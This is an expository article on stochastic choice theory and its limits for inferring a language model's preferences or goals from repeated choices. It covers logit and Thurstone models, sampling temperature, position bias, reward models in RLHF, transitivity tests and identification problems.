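# What stochastic choice theory says about inferring an AI system's goals from behavior

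## Choices, utilities and noise

Stochastic choice theory is the branch of economics and psychology that studies choosers who do not always pick the same thing from the same options. In the textbook *Stochastic Choice Theory*, Strzalecki (2025) notes that people reverse a substantial fraction of their choices when offered the same options again, whether minutes or days later. AI systems are often inconsistent too, and researchers who want to know what an AI system values now give it the same choices many times and infer its values from the answers.

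Suppose a researcher describes two outcomes, a and b, to a language model, asks which it would prefer, and repeats the question 100 times. The model picks a 73 times and b 27 times. The count alone doesn't show whether the model wants a more than b, how much more, or whether it would give up something else to get a. The count could come from a mild preference for a, or from a strong preference partly hidden by a badly designed question. It could also come from no preference, if the model always picks the first option and a came first in 73 of the questions. To infer what the model wants from the count, the researcher needs an assumption about where the variation comes from.

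### Menus, rankings and utilities

A menu is the set of options available in one choice, such as {a, b}. An option's choice frequency is the share of times the chooser picks it when offered the same menu repeatedly. If the chooser picks option a in 73 of 100 choices from {a, b}, then a's choice frequency is 73%. Because of sampling error, the long-run frequency could plausibly be anywhere from about 64% to 81%.

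A ranking orders all the options from best to worst. A utility function u gives each option a number, such that u(x) is greater than u(y) exactly when x ranks above y. The utility is ordinal if only the order of the numbers matters. Scores of 3, 2 and 0 for a, b and c then describe the same chooser as scores of 300, 1 and 0. In a cardinal utility, the gaps matter too, and only the zero and unit are arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. Scores of 3, 2 and 0 then mean that the improvement from c to b is twice as large as the improvement from b to a.

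A chooser who always makes the same choice from the same options reveals only ordinal utility, which is how it ranks them. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, Krishnamurthy (2025) studies how to infer what an adversary's radar is maximizing from its responses to probes. He argues that a single best estimate of the utility is not useful there, because any increasing transformation of a utility function leads to the same choices. The answer should instead be a set of utility functions. When choices vary, the variation may supply some of the missing information. Suppose a chooser picks a over b 73% of the time and a over c 95% of the time. This may mean that c lies further below a than b does, but that depends on what makes the choices vary.

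The standard account is the random utility model. In it, the chooser always picks the best option on the menu, but the utility by which it judges varies at random from one occasion to the next. There are two common ways to write this down:

- In an additive noise model, each option x has a fixed utility v(x) plus a random term ε(x), and the chooser picks whichever option has the largest v(x) + ε(x).
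- In a mixture of rankings, each complete ranking has a probability. The choice frequency of a from a menu is the total probability of the rankings that place a above everything else on that menu.

Im (2024), in slides on Strzalecki's book, reports that for a finite set of options, the two forms can produce exactly the same set of choice frequencies, provided the random terms may follow any smooth distribution. Choice data therefore cannot be used to tell which form is right. A researcher gets utility gaps from one form and shares of rankings from the other.

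When the options come in pairs and the noise has the same distribution for every pair, an additive noise model reduces to a link function, an increasing function F that turns a utility difference into a choice probability: P(a over b) = F(v(a) − v(b)). A difference of zero gives 50%. Under the logistic link, which defines the logit model (called Bradley–Terry for pairs), a probability of 73% corresponds to a difference of 0.99. Under a link based on the normal distribution, it corresponds to 0.61. Neither number has natural units, and the 73 picks give no reason to prefer one link to the other.

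A quantity is identified if unlimited data of the given kind are compatible with only one value of it. If several values fit the data equally well, together they form the identified set. Suppose a language model chooses a over b 73% of the time, and the researcher never offers a third option, c. The model might rank the options a, b, c on 73% of occasions and b, a, c on the rest, or it might rank them c, a, b on 73% of occasions and c, b, a on the rest. Both mixtures produce the same 73% for a over b, but if all three options were offered, the model would pick a 73% of the time under the first mixture and c every time under the second. Repeating the original question reduces statistical error, but only a different kind of data (here, a larger menu) or a further assumption can narrow the identified set.

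### Where the theory came from

Louis Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927) started from a single observer who repeatedly compares the same two weights or handwriting samples and does not always give the same answer. Thurstone supposed that the impression each specimen makes varies along a bell curve, and he calculated the distance between two specimens from the proportion of judgments in favor of each. In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived a closely related rule from an axiom about odds. Block and Marschak studied probabilities over whole rankings in *Random Orderings and Stochastic Theories of Response*, a 1959 discussion paper published in 1960. In the 1970s the economist Daniel McFadden turned the theory into a practical forecasting tool.

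McFadden also interpreted the randomness differently. Thurstone had attributed it to variation within one person, whereas McFadden assumed that each traveler had a definite preference between car and train, and used randomness to represent differences in taste that the analyst could not see. The mathematics is nearly the same under both interpretations, so we can't tell from a choice frequency alone which one applies.

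The best-known early test was a forecast of ridership on BART, the San Francisco Bay Area's rail system, before it opened. McFadden recalls in Access Magazine that his team predicted BART would carry 6.3% of work trips, while the official forecast was about 15%. The actual share in 1975 was 6.2%. He says the team was to some extent "right for the wrong reasons", because it had overestimated how willing people were to walk to public transport and how much they would use buses once BART was running. The forecast was accurate even though some of the estimates of people's tastes behind it were wrong, so accurate prediction is weaker evidence about what people want than it seems.

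### Four ways to reach 73 out of 100

Random sampling gives language models a source of variation that people do not have, at least not in so clean a form. The model computes a token score for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The software then draws one token at random, favoring those with higher scores, and a setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) make models answer with a single token, "A" or "B", and show that this sampling rule is exactly a logit model. The token scores take the place of utilities, and the temperature sets the size of the noise.

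If sampling is the only source of variation, the researcher can therefore change the 73% by changing the temperature. A model that picks option a 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 will pick it about 88% of the time at 0.5, about 62% at 2, and almost always near zero. Its token scores are the same at every temperature, so a language model's choice frequency means little unless the temperature is also known.

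Choices can also depend on presentation, meaning anything about the question that ought to be irrelevant, such as which option comes first, which letter labels it, or how the prompt words the request. Suppose the researcher lists a first in 50 questions and b first in the other 50. One model picks a all 50 times when it is listed first and 23 times when it is listed second, for a total of 73. Another model picks a 36 times in one order and 37 times in the other, for the same total. The first model mostly favors whichever option is listed first, while the second favors a in either order.

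Effects of this size are common. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) tested four language models as judges, each on 1,200 pairs shown in both orders. When the judges had to choose, they picked the same position both times, and so reversed their verdict, in 24% (GPT-OSS-120b) to 53% (DeepSeek-V3.1) of pairs. Some of those reversals could be sampling noise on close calls. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), a set of political science replications, measured sampling noise and order effects separately for one model. Replaying 493 identical requests gave the same winner 98.6% of the time, while swapping the order flipped nearly 9% of the answers. For that model, at least, presentation order mattered a good deal more than sampling noise.

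The usual remedy for position bias is to ask every question in both orders and pool the counts, as Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) do in *Utility Engineering*, a study of what language models value. Pooling keeps the bias from favoring either option, but it also makes the bias look like noise and pulls the choice frequency toward 50%. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) points out that a model that always picks the first text scores exactly 50%, the same as a perfectly indifferent model. Across the 27 runs examined there, the share of first-listed picks ranged from 11% to 92%. In one case, position decided 72% of a model's verdicts on its own product descriptions. Model-written text won 83% of the comparisons that came out the same way in both orders, but only 63% of all comparisons. Balancing the order also doesn't remove the effects of wording. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other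 Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) found that the choice of prompt can strengthen or weaken the influence of such biases.

Choices can also vary because of error or inattention, when the chooser has a settled preference but sometimes fails to act on it. A chooser who always prefers a, but takes in only 46 of the 100 questions and guesses on the other 54, will pick a about 73 times (46 from attention and about 27 from luck), even if the preference is very strong. If attention lapses equally often on every menu, the better option is chosen 73% of the time whether it is far better or barely better, so the frequencies contain no information about strength of preference. Im's slides list such models, including "trembling hands" and "random consideration", as alternatives to random utility.

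Buchanan and Foster provide some evidence on how much this matters for language models. They offered models menus of investments, some of which included an asset plainly worse than another, and the models almost always rejected the worse asset. A model that guessed on half its questions could not do that. This result is reassuring for short questions about two numbers, but less reassuring for long or confusing scenarios.

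Finally, the 100 answers may come from 100 different choosers. If 73 people would always pick a and 27 would always pick b, then 73% is not the probability that any one of them picks a. Such lasting differences in preference are called heterogeneity. Thurstone recognized that the bell curve, which was part of how he defined the scale for one observer, became an assumption when applied to a group, and that it was safe only if the group was not "split in some curious way" by prejudices about what it was judging.

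Repeated responses from a single language model seem free of this problem. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) treats the variation in one model's responses as sampling noise and therefore rejects the mixed logit model, a version of logit in which utilities differ between choosers. That seems right for one model under one set of instructions, but less so when a study pools answers across several personas or system prompts, since each could produce its own stable preference.

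A total of 73 is consistent with all four explanations. Distinguishing between them requires details that the total doesn't include, such as the temperature, the order of the options in each question, and who answered it.

### Who is choosing

Researchers use stochastic choice models to make two different kinds of inference about AI. In one, the AI system is the chooser, and researchers try to infer its preferences. Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 language models to choose between two at a time. They then fitted a utility function to the answers using a model derived from Thurstone's. Buchanan and Foster's investment menus are another example of this kind of inference.

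In the other inference, the choosers are human raters, and developers train an AI system on the result. The main method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *RENEW* (2026) traces to 2017 work by Christiano and colleagues. In its usual form for language models, people mark the better of two answers to the same prompt. Developers then fit a reward model, a function that scores any answer, by finding the scores that make the recorded comparisons most likely under Bradley–Terry. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls this the canonical approach. They then train the language model further to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. In the standard pipeline, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) outlines, a penalty keeps the language model from drifting too far from its starting point.

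The same formula is used for AI choosers and human raters, but researchers can control and observe more with an AI. They can often set its temperature, replay an identical question and, in open models, read the token scores directly. Human raters have no temperature setting, and they have lasting disagreements with one another. If 73 of 100 raters prefer answer a, Bradley–Terry estimates a utility gap of 0.99 whether every rater leans mildly toward a or the raters are split into two camps with fixed, opposing preferences.

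The results also concern different parties. A reward model estimates what raters favor. Mazeika and colleagues warn against confusing this estimate with the values of the language model that developers train on it, which may have learned different ones.

In both settings, "utility" means a set of numbers that represents choices. These numbers may or may not also describe a goal, meaning something an AI system would pursue with plans and tools when nobody is giving it options to choose from. Buchanan and Foster liken their models' one-token answers to fast, associative judgment in people, as opposed to deliberate reasoning.

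## What choice frequencies reveal when the noise distribution is known

The most favorable case for inferring preferences from behavior is an additive noise model in which the researcher knows the exact noise distribution and only the utilities are unknown. Choice frequencies then determine the order of the options and, up to a choice of unit, the differences in utility between them.

### From odds to utility gaps

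The algebra is simplest when the noise terms are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve that statisticians use to model extremes such as the highest flood of the year. The probability that the noise ε(x) falls below a number t is then exp(−exp(−t/s)), where s is the noise scale. A larger s means more widely spread noise.

A change of variable turns the choice into a race. Let T(x) = exp(−(v(x) + ε(x))/s), so that the option the chooser picks, the one with the largest noisy utility, has the smallest T. With Gumbel noise, T(x) has the same distribution as the waiting time for an event that happens at a constant average rate of exp(v(x)/s), like the next click of a Geiger counter. If several counters run side by side, the chance that a particular one clicks first is its share of the combined rate. The chooser therefore picks a from a menu M with probability

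P(a from M) = exp(v(a)/s) / Σ exp(v(x)/s),

where the sum runs over every option x in M. This is the logit model. For a pair, dividing P(a over b) by P(b over a) and taking the logarithm gives

log [P(a over b) / P(b over a)] = (v(a) − v(b)) / s.

The researcher can estimate the left side by counting choices. If the system chooses a over b 75% of the time, the odds are 3 to 1 and their natural logarithm is 1.10, so the utility of a is 1.10 noise scales above that of b.

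Every choice frequency stays the same if the researcher adds the same constant to all the utilities, since the constant cancels in every utility difference, or multiplies all the utilities and s by the same positive number. Any other adjustment, such as squaring the utilities, changes at least one frequency. Once the researcher has picked a zero and set s to 1, only one set of utilities fits the frequencies.

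Thurstone's normal noise works similarly. In the simplest version of his model, Case V, the noise terms are independent and have the same standard deviation σ for every option. The difference between two of them then has standard deviation σ√2, so v(a) − v(b) = σ√2 × z, where z is the point that a standard normal variable falls below with probability P(a over b). If a is chosen over b 75% of the time, z is about 0.67. The same two changes do not change the frequencies here either.

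### What survives a change of link

Suppose a beats b 75% of the time and b beats c 90% of the time, and a researcher wants to forecast how often a beats c. Under any link, the researcher converts the two frequencies into utility gaps, adds them, and converts the total back into a frequency. The table shows the results for three links. The third link comes from the Cauchy distribution, which is bell-shaped but produces very large errors far more often than the normal distribution. The utility gaps in each row have their own unit, so only their ratios and the forecasts can be compared between rows.

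| Link | Gap from b to a | Gap from c to b | Ratio of the gaps | Forecast for a over c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 1.10 | 2.20 | 2.0 | 96.4% |
| Normal | 0.67 | 1.28 | 1.9 | 97.5% |
| Cauchy | 1.00 | 3.08 | 3.1 | 92.3% |

All three links must rank a above b above c, because each turns a gap of zero into a probability of 50% and a larger gap into a higher probability. But the relative sizes of the gaps depend on the link. The gap between b and c is either about two or about three times the gap between a and b, and the forecast share of choices in which c beats a ranges from 2.5% to 7.7%.

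The logistic and normal rows are close, as is typical. A table in Luce's 1959 book shows that the two links' pairwise predictions are virtually identical. Telling 96.4% from 97.5% would take well over a thousand comparisons of a with c, even if the other two frequencies were known exactly. The two links agree less near certainty. A frequency of 99.9% implies a gap 6.3 times as large as 75% does under the logistic link, 4.6 times under the normal link, and 318 times under the Cauchy link. When a chooser almost always picks the same option, the estimated size of its preference depends mostly on which link is assumed.

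### Why Gumbel noise

Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, proved that independent noise distributions other than Gumbel can give exactly the same logistic frequencies for pairwise choices. Gumbel is the only such distribution that produces the logit model when the model must hold for menus of three as well as pairs.

One of these alternatives is the mirror image of the Gumbel distribution, with the long tail on the left. Carson, Sun and Sun (2024) point out in *Random Utility Models with Skewed Random Components* that the two distributions give the same choice probabilities for two options but can give very different ones for three or more. In the running example, if the researcher offers a, b and c together, Gumbel noise with the logistic gaps from the table gives shares of 73.0%, 24.3% and 2.7%. Mirror-image noise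 with the same gaps gives 74.7%, 24.7% and 0.7%. The worst option is about four times as likely to be chosen under Gumbel noise, although pairwise comparisons could never distinguish the two distributions.

Yellott also found a fairly natural reason to single out Gumbel noise. Suppose a person can choose one drink from a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk. If they are instead offered ten identical servings of each, and can still choose only one, it seems reasonable that the total probability of choosing coffee should stay the same. Among models with independent, identically distributed noise, only Gumbel noise guarantees this for every set of utilities and every number of copies.

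The logit formula can also arise without any noise in the utilities. Fudenberg, Iijima and Strzalecki (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Revealed Perturbed Utility*, study a chooser that sets its choice probabilities p(x) by weighing expected utility against a penalty for concentrating probability on few options. If it maximizes Σ p(x)v(x) − s Σ p(x) log p(x), the best probabilities are exactly the logit ones. Such a chooser might randomize on purpose, or it might find precise choice difficult. A good logit fit is therefore not evidence that the chooser makes mistakes. The inferred utility gaps are the same either way, so a researcher who only wants the utilities doesn't need to know which process produced the choices.

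### The missing unit

The log odds reveal only the ratio (v(a) − v(b))/s, not the size of the value gap or the noise scale separately. A chooser with a gap of 2 and a noise scale of 2 has log odds of 1, and so does a chooser with a gap of 1 and a noise scale of 1. Both pick a 73% of the time, so even unlimited data on choices between a and b could not distinguish them.

Comparing the strength of two systems' preferences requires knowing how noisy each system's choices are. Suppose one language model picks a over b 73% of the time and another does so 88% of the time, so the log odds are about 1 and 2. The second model could have twice the utility gap between a and b, or it could have the same gap and half the noise, which is what halving the sampling temperature would produce.

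For a single chooser, the ratio of two utility gaps can be inferred without knowing the noise scale s, because s cancels if it is the same for both questions. In the running example, the logistic link implies that the gap between b and c is twice the gap between a and b. But if the researcher asked about a and b in a long, confusing prompt that doubled the noise, the two gaps are actually equal. The same problem arises with human raters when some prompts are harder to judge than others.

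Comparing choosers requires a common standard. If two choosers also choose between $10 and nothing, the researcher can divide each one's gap between a and b by its gap between $10 and nothing. This cancels the noise scale and leaves an exchange rate, which is how many times as much getting a instead of b matters to that chooser as getting $10 does. These rates can be compared between choosers, but to read them as strengths of preference, the researcher must also assume that $10 matters equally to both.

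### Adding a third option

Knowing the noise distribution is a strong assumption, but a researcher can check its consequences without knowing any utilities. In the logit formula, the probabilities of choosing a and b from a given menu have the same denominator, so the odds between them are exp((v(a) − v(b))/s). Adding a third option does not change these odds, a property called the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). Conversely, Fudenberg and colleagues explain that IIA implies the logit model if every option has some chance of being chosen and the researcher observes all menus of two and three options. Under these conditions, a researcher can test the logit model by testing IIA.

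In the standard counterexample to IIA, a traveler takes the car half the time and a red bus half the time. The bus company then adds a blue bus that is identical except for its color. IIA keeps the odds between car and red bus at 1 to 1, and the two buses are equally attractive, so each option must get a third. A more plausible result is 50% for the car and 25% for each bus, which changes the odds between car and red bus to 2 to 1. A researcher who offers a language model "cure malaria", "eradicate malaria" and "cure tuberculosis" as three separate options may run into the same problem.

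The problem is the assumption that noise is independent across options, so replacing Gumbel noise with normal noise does not help. Three equally good options with independent, identically distributed noise each get a third by symmetry, whatever the distribution. The model omits the fact that anything that puts the traveler off one bus also puts them off the other. McFadden's nested logit model allows for this by grouping similar options into nests and letting the noise within each nest be correlated. Each nest has a parameter λ between 0 and 1. In this example, the car's share is 1/(1 + 2^λ), which is one third when λ is 1 (independent noise) and approaches one half as λ approaches zero.

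Pairwise data include no larger menus, so a researcher cannot use them to check whether the odds between two options change when the menu grows. The logit model still restricts pairwise frequencies through what Luce called the product rule. In three independent choices, the cycle "a over b, b over c, c over a" must be exactly as likely as the reverse cycle. In the running example, each cycle has a probability of 2.4%. If the researcher measured a over c at 92.3% instead of 96.4%, the data would violate the product rule but fit Cauchy noise perfectly.

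### When some pairs are harder to compare

A weaker condition holds for every link. Strong stochastic transitivity requires that if a usually beats b and b usually beats c, then a beats c at least as often as either:

If P(a over b) ≥ 1/2 and P(b over c) ≥ 1/2, then P(a over c) ≥ max{P(a over b), P(b over c)}.

This condition holds because the gap between a and c is the sum of the other two gaps, neither of which is negative, and a larger gap means a higher probability. All three forecasts in the table are above 90%, as the condition requires. If real choices violate the condition, the model cannot fit them with any link function.

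Real choices often violate strong stochastic transitivity. *Moderate Utility*, by He and Natenzon, retells Savage's example of a child who cannot decide between a bicycle and a pony. The child always chooses the same bicycle with a bell added over the plain one. This condition would then require the child to always choose the bicycle with the bell over the pony too, but the child still hesitates between the two.

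Tversky and Russo observed this pattern in 1969, when they asked prison inmates in Michigan which of two rectangles was larger. The inmates compared one rectangle with each of two slightly smaller ones, which were equal in area. They picked the larger rectangle 85% of the time when the other had a similar shape, but only 67% of the time when it had a different shape. When female túngara frogs chose between recorded mating calls, they chose call B over A in 63% of trials and A over C in 84%, but B over C in only 69%. He and Natenzon report similar violations in choices between lotteries.

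A model with normal noise can produce such violations if each option has its own variance. Let a, b and c have mean utilities of 1.2, 1 and 0, with independent normal noise and standard deviations of 0.1, 0.1 and 10. Option c might be an outcome described so vaguely that the chooser reads it differently every time. Dividing each difference in means by the standard deviation of the difference in noise gives these frequencies:

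| Pair | Difference in means | Standard deviation of the difference | Choice frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| a over b | 0.2 | 0.14 | 92.1% |
| b over c | 1.0 | 10.0 | 54.0% |
| a over c | 1.2 | 10.0 | 54.8% |

Strong stochastic transitivity requires a to be chosen over c at least 92.1% of the time, but the actual figure is 54.8%. The option with the higher mean still wins a majority in every pair, because a normal variable with a positive mean is positive more than half the time, whatever its variance. The majorities therefore give the correct ranking, but a researcher who assumed equal variances would get the distances badly wrong. Judging by the first two rows, a would appear to be about 14 times as far above b as b is above c, when the true ratio is one fifth.

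With three options, letting the variances differ and estimating them from the same data does not solve the problem. Fixing the zero and unit of the utility scale still leaves four unknowns, two utilities and two standard deviations, but there are only three pairwise frequencies to estimate them from.

### Moderate utility

The moderate utility model, which Henry Halff proposed in 1976, is a compromise. It keeps a utility for each option but divides each gap by a distance d between the two options:

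P(a over b) = F((v(a) − v(b)) / d(a, b)).

A small advantage decides the choice between two bicycles, which are close together, but has little effect on the choice between a bicycle and a pony, which are far apart. The distance can be almost anything that obeys the triangle inequality, which requires that the distance from a to c not exceed the distance from a to b plus the distance from b to c. The unequal-variance example fits this form, with the standard deviation of the difference in noise as the distance. Pairwise choices under nested logit also fit, with λ as the distance between two options in the same nest.

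He and Natenzon proved that the model has exactly one testable implication for pairwise choices, moderate stochastic transitivity. If a usually beats b and b usually beats c, then a must beat c more often than the smaller of those two frequencies, unless all three are equal. With frequencies of 60% and 80%, the strong condition requires at least 80% for a over c, while the moderate one requires only more than 60%. The model implies this condition because the utility gap from a to c is the sum of the gaps from a to b and from b to c, while the distance from a to c is at most the sum of the corresponding distances, so the ratio of gap to distance for a and c cannot be lower than both of the other ratios.

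The rectangles, the lotteries, the frogs and the unequal-variance example all satisfy the condition, but it still rules out many patterns of choice. If a beats b and b beats c 95% of the time each, a must beat c at least 95% of the time, whereas a rule that required only consistent majorities would accept 51%. With five options, the condition permits fewer than one in 17 of the orderings of the choice frequencies that consistent majorities allow.

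Under moderate utility, pairwise choices among a finite set of options still reveal the ranking, since a beats b more than half the time exactly when v(a) is greater than v(b). They also reveal something about the distances between options. If a beats b more often than a beats c, and b beats c at least half the time but less often than a does, then a must be closer to b than to c. But the choices alone don't reveal the size of the utility gaps, because a lopsided frequency could come from a large gap or a short distance.

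Measuring the distances independently would help. In later work, He and Natenzon (2024) measure the complexity of a tradeoff by the distance between the options in a space of attributes, and apply this measure to the rectangles. Height and width are natural attributes for rectangles, but it is much less clear which attributes to use when the options are states of the world described in a sentence.

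### Can a test detect the wrong model?

Makur and Singh (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models*, develop a formal test of whether any utilities could have produced a set of comparisons under a given link F. The test fits utilities to half the comparisons and checks the predicted frequencies against the other half. They measure misfit by roughly the root-mean-square error in those frequencies. When every pair of n options gets k comparisons, the smallest misfit that any test can reliably detect shrinks in proportion to 1/√(nk). Going from 25 to 100 comparisons per pair therefore halves it.

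Makur and Singh applied the test to the LMSYS chatbot leaderboard, where people compare answers from two language models, so the chatbots are the options and the people are the choosers. They repeated the test with many random splits of the data, using a threshold that about 5% of results would exceed if the model were correct. About 10% of the results exceeded it with small groups of chatbots, and about 60% did with 21 chatbots. The logistic and normal links both fitted poorly at that size, so switching from one to the other would not fix the problem.

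That result shows a real departure from the model, but it is weaker evidence of intransitive preferences than it looks. Makur and Singh recorded which answer came first, and their test counts any effect of position as misfit, so some of the departure may be ordinary position bias. The test also becomes more sensitive as the number of options grows, so part of the rise from 10% to 60% could reflect better detection of misfit that was also present in the small groups.

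In *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, Singh and Davidov (2026) look more directly for cycles. They work mainly with comparisons that have a numerical result, such as a winning margin, and split the average results into a part that utility gaps can explain and a cyclical part. They find persistent cycles among teams in National Basketball Association data.

They also prove that if the pairs chosen for comparison contain no closed loop, some set of utilities will always fit the results exactly, so such a test cannot detect any departure, however large the sample. This happens when a researcher saves money by comparing every option only with a single reference option. The fit will be perfect under the logistic, normal or Cauchy link, even if the options would form cycles when compared with one another.

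## What choice frequencies reveal when the noise distribution is unknown

Researchers rarely know the noise distribution. They can count how often a chooser picks a over b, but they cannot observe the noise. Without any assumption about the noise, the count doesn't even show which option has the higher utility. In *Time Will Tell*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021) say that inferring preferences is impossible under these conditions.

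Suppose a chooser compares a and b many times, each time picking the option with the higher utility after noise is added. On 60% of occasions, a's noisy utility is higher by 1, and on the other 40%, b's is higher by 2. The chooser therefore picks a 60% of the time. But a's noisy utility minus b's averages 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2. If the noise averages zero, as this kind of model assumes, that average is the true utility difference, so b has the higher utility.

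If a second chooser's noisy gap is +2 on 60% of occasions and −1 on 40%, option a still wins 60% of the time, but its average advantage is +0.8. The two choosers behave identically however often the researcher repeats the question. Even more lopsided frequencies don't show which option is better on average. A chooser whose noisy gap is +1 on 99% of occasions and −100 on 1% picks a 99 times in 100, but its average gap is −0.01.

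The choice frequency for a pair gives the probability that the noisy gap is positive, but not how far above or below zero it tends to be. An earlier version of the paper, by Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018), calls this result well known among specialists and adds that it also means a researcher can "learn" anything by assuming suitable noise. It cites Buschena and Zilberman's 2000 study of choices between gambles. When the analysis assumed that all choices were equally noisy, the data favored alternatives to expected utility theory, in which people weight the utility of each outcome by its probability. When the amount of noise could vary, the same data gave no reason to abandon the theory. A related problem arises when agents act over many steps and their degree of rationality is unknown.

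One could say that picking a 60% of the time is the same as preferring a. This defines preference by the median of the noisy gap in utility instead of its mean. The definition is adequate for predicting which option will be chosen most often. It is less adequate if the utilities are meant to measure how much is at stake, because it ignores the possibility that the chooser has less frequent but much stronger reasons for b.

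### What each assumption adds

Assumptions about the noise form a ladder, and each step lets a researcher infer more from the same pairwise choices.

| Assumption about the noise | What the choice frequencies then reveal |
|---|---|
| None beyond an average of zero | Nothing about which option has the higher utility |
| Median of zero for every pair | The better option in each pair offered |
| Symmetric for every pair | The same |
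| One common but unknown link | The order of options that share a comparison, and relative gaps if the options vary enough |
| One known link | All utility gaps, in units of the noise scale |

If the noise has a median of zero, it favors a as often as it favors b, so the option chosen more often must have the higher utility. The opening example violates this condition. The true gap there is −0.2, so the noise is +1.2 on 60% of occasions and −1.8 on 40%, which averages zero but favors a more often than b. The condition still allows the amount of noise to differ from pair to pair, which is why majorities gave the correct ranking when one option was described too vaguely to judge consistently.

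Symmetric noise has a median equal to its mean, so under symmetry we can infer that the option chosen more than half the time has the higher utility. Logistic and normal noise are both symmetric. With choice data alone, assuming symmetry allows no more inferences than assuming a zero median, but it becomes more useful when response times are available.

Under either assumption, majority choices cannot form a cycle, because utilities are ordinary numbers. Real majority choices sometimes do form one, which means that either the assumption about noise is wrong or no utilities exist, but the cycle doesn't show which. *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2023) gives an example in which x, y and z have fixed utilities of 3, 2 and 1. When x is compared with y, or y with z, the noise added to the utility difference is +1 two thirds of the time and −2 one third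 of the time. When x is compared with z, it is +6 one third of the time and −3 two thirds of the time. The noise averages zero in all three comparisons, yet x is chosen over y, y over z, and z over x, each two thirds of the time.

A common link is a much stronger assumption, because it requires the noise to have the same distribution for every pair. It lets us compare two options through a third. If a is chosen over c 80% of the time and b is chosen over c 70% of the time, then a has higher utility than b, even if we never observe a choice between a and b. Without a common link, b might have the higher utility but be chosen over c less often because the comparison between b and c is noisier.

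With a common link, choice frequencies can also reveal the relative sizes of utility gaps, because equal frequencies must come from equal gaps. Suppose a beats b, b beats c and c beats d, each 60% of the time. Then d is three times as far below a as b is, whatever the link. The frequencies for a over c and a over d also give the link's values at two and three times the original gap. With many closely spaced options, the researcher could measure any gap by counting equal steps.

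This fails with few options. In the earlier example, a beats b 75% of the time, b beats c 90% and a beats c 96%. For any ratio of the b–c gap to the a–b gap greater than 1, some increasing link fits these frequencies. The logistic link gives a ratio of 2.0. Developers who train language models on human comparisons also have to choose a link without knowing the true one.

### Maximum score

A researcher can sometimes estimate the sizes of utility differences without assuming a common link by assuming more about the utilities. Charles Manski's maximum score method, introduced in 1975, applies when options have measurable attributes and utility is a weighted sum of them. The researcher tries different weights and keeps the ones that correctly predict the most choices. The method requires only that the noise have a median of zero at every combination of attributes, so some questions can be far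 noisier than others.

Suppose a researcher asks a chooser whether it would accept a delay in exchange for an extra $12. The researcher asks about delays of one, two, three and four hours, 100 times each, and the chooser accepts 90, 60, 45 and 30 times. If an hour of delay costs the chooser $5, it should accept the two shorter delays and refuse the two longer ones. A cost of $5 an hour therefore predicts 90 + 60 + 55 + 70 = 275 of the 400 choices correctly. A cost of $3.50 predicts 265 correctly, and a cost of $8 predicts 255.

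Every cost between $4 and $6 predicts the same 275 choices, so that range is the identified set. Asking about a delay of two and a half hours would narrow it by showing whether the cost is above or below $4.80. To reach a single value, the researcher needs an attribute that varies continuously over a wide enough range. A logit model would have given a single value from the original four questions, but part of its precision would have come from the assumed shape of the noise.

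The method also needs a lot of data, because its error shrinks with the cube root of the number of choices. Halving the error takes about eight times as many choices, compared with four times for a correctly specified logit model. The method also depends on using the right weighted sum of attributes. This works well for options described in dollars and hours, but one-sentence descriptions of world events have no obvious list of attributes.

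### When the options themselves shape the noise

The assumption that noise has a zero median can fail when the chooser is more likely to notice some options than others. In *Stochastic Choice and Consideration Sets* (2014), Manzini and Mariotti model a chooser with a fixed ranking who notices each option with some probability and picks the best one it has noticed. Suppose a is better than b, but the chooser notices a only 40% of the time and always notices b. It then picks a 40% of the time and b the other 60%. A researcher who infers preference from the majority choice would wrongly conclude that b is better, and more repetitions would only make the researcher more confident in that conclusion.

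Comparing choices across menus can correct the mistake if the chooser may also pick nothing. Suppose it notices b 90% of the time instead of always. Offered both options, it picks a 40% of the time, b 54% of the time (90% of the remaining 60%), and nothing 6% of the time. Offered b alone, it picks b 90% of the time, and offered a alone, it picks a 40% of the time. Adding a to the menu makes it pick b less often, but adding b doesn't change how often it picks a, so a must rank higher.

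This inference assumes that the chance of noticing an option doesn't depend on what else is on the menu, which may be false for a long list. It also uses data on how often the system picks nothing, which many experiments don't collect. If a researcher makes a language model answer "A" or "B" every time, it can't pick nothing, so a menu of one option produces no information.

Inattention can also be a reasonable response to the cost of thinking. Matějka and McKay (2015) study this in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*. Their chooser starts with expectations about the options, can pay to learn more, and decides how much learning is worthwhile. When the cost is proportional to the information gained, measured as a reduction in entropy, the choice odds are

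log [P(a over b) / P(b over a)] = (v(a) − v(b)) / λ + log [P₀(a) / P₀(b)].

Here λ is the utility the chooser gives up per unit of information, and v(a) and v(b) are the options' actual values on this occasion. P₀(a) is the chooser's average probability of picking a across all the situations it thought possible. The last term acts exactly like extra utility for whichever option the chooser expected to be better.

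Suppose the chooser believes there is a 65% chance that a is better than b by λ, and a 35% chance that it is worse by λ. The chooser's best strategy is to pick a 93% of the time when it is better and 63% of the time when it is worse, so the overall probability of picking a, P₀(a), is 82%. A researcher who repeats the question only in the situation where a is worse will see the chooser pick a 63% of the time. The ordinary logit formula would then put the utility of a about 0.55λ above that of b, when it is actually λ below.

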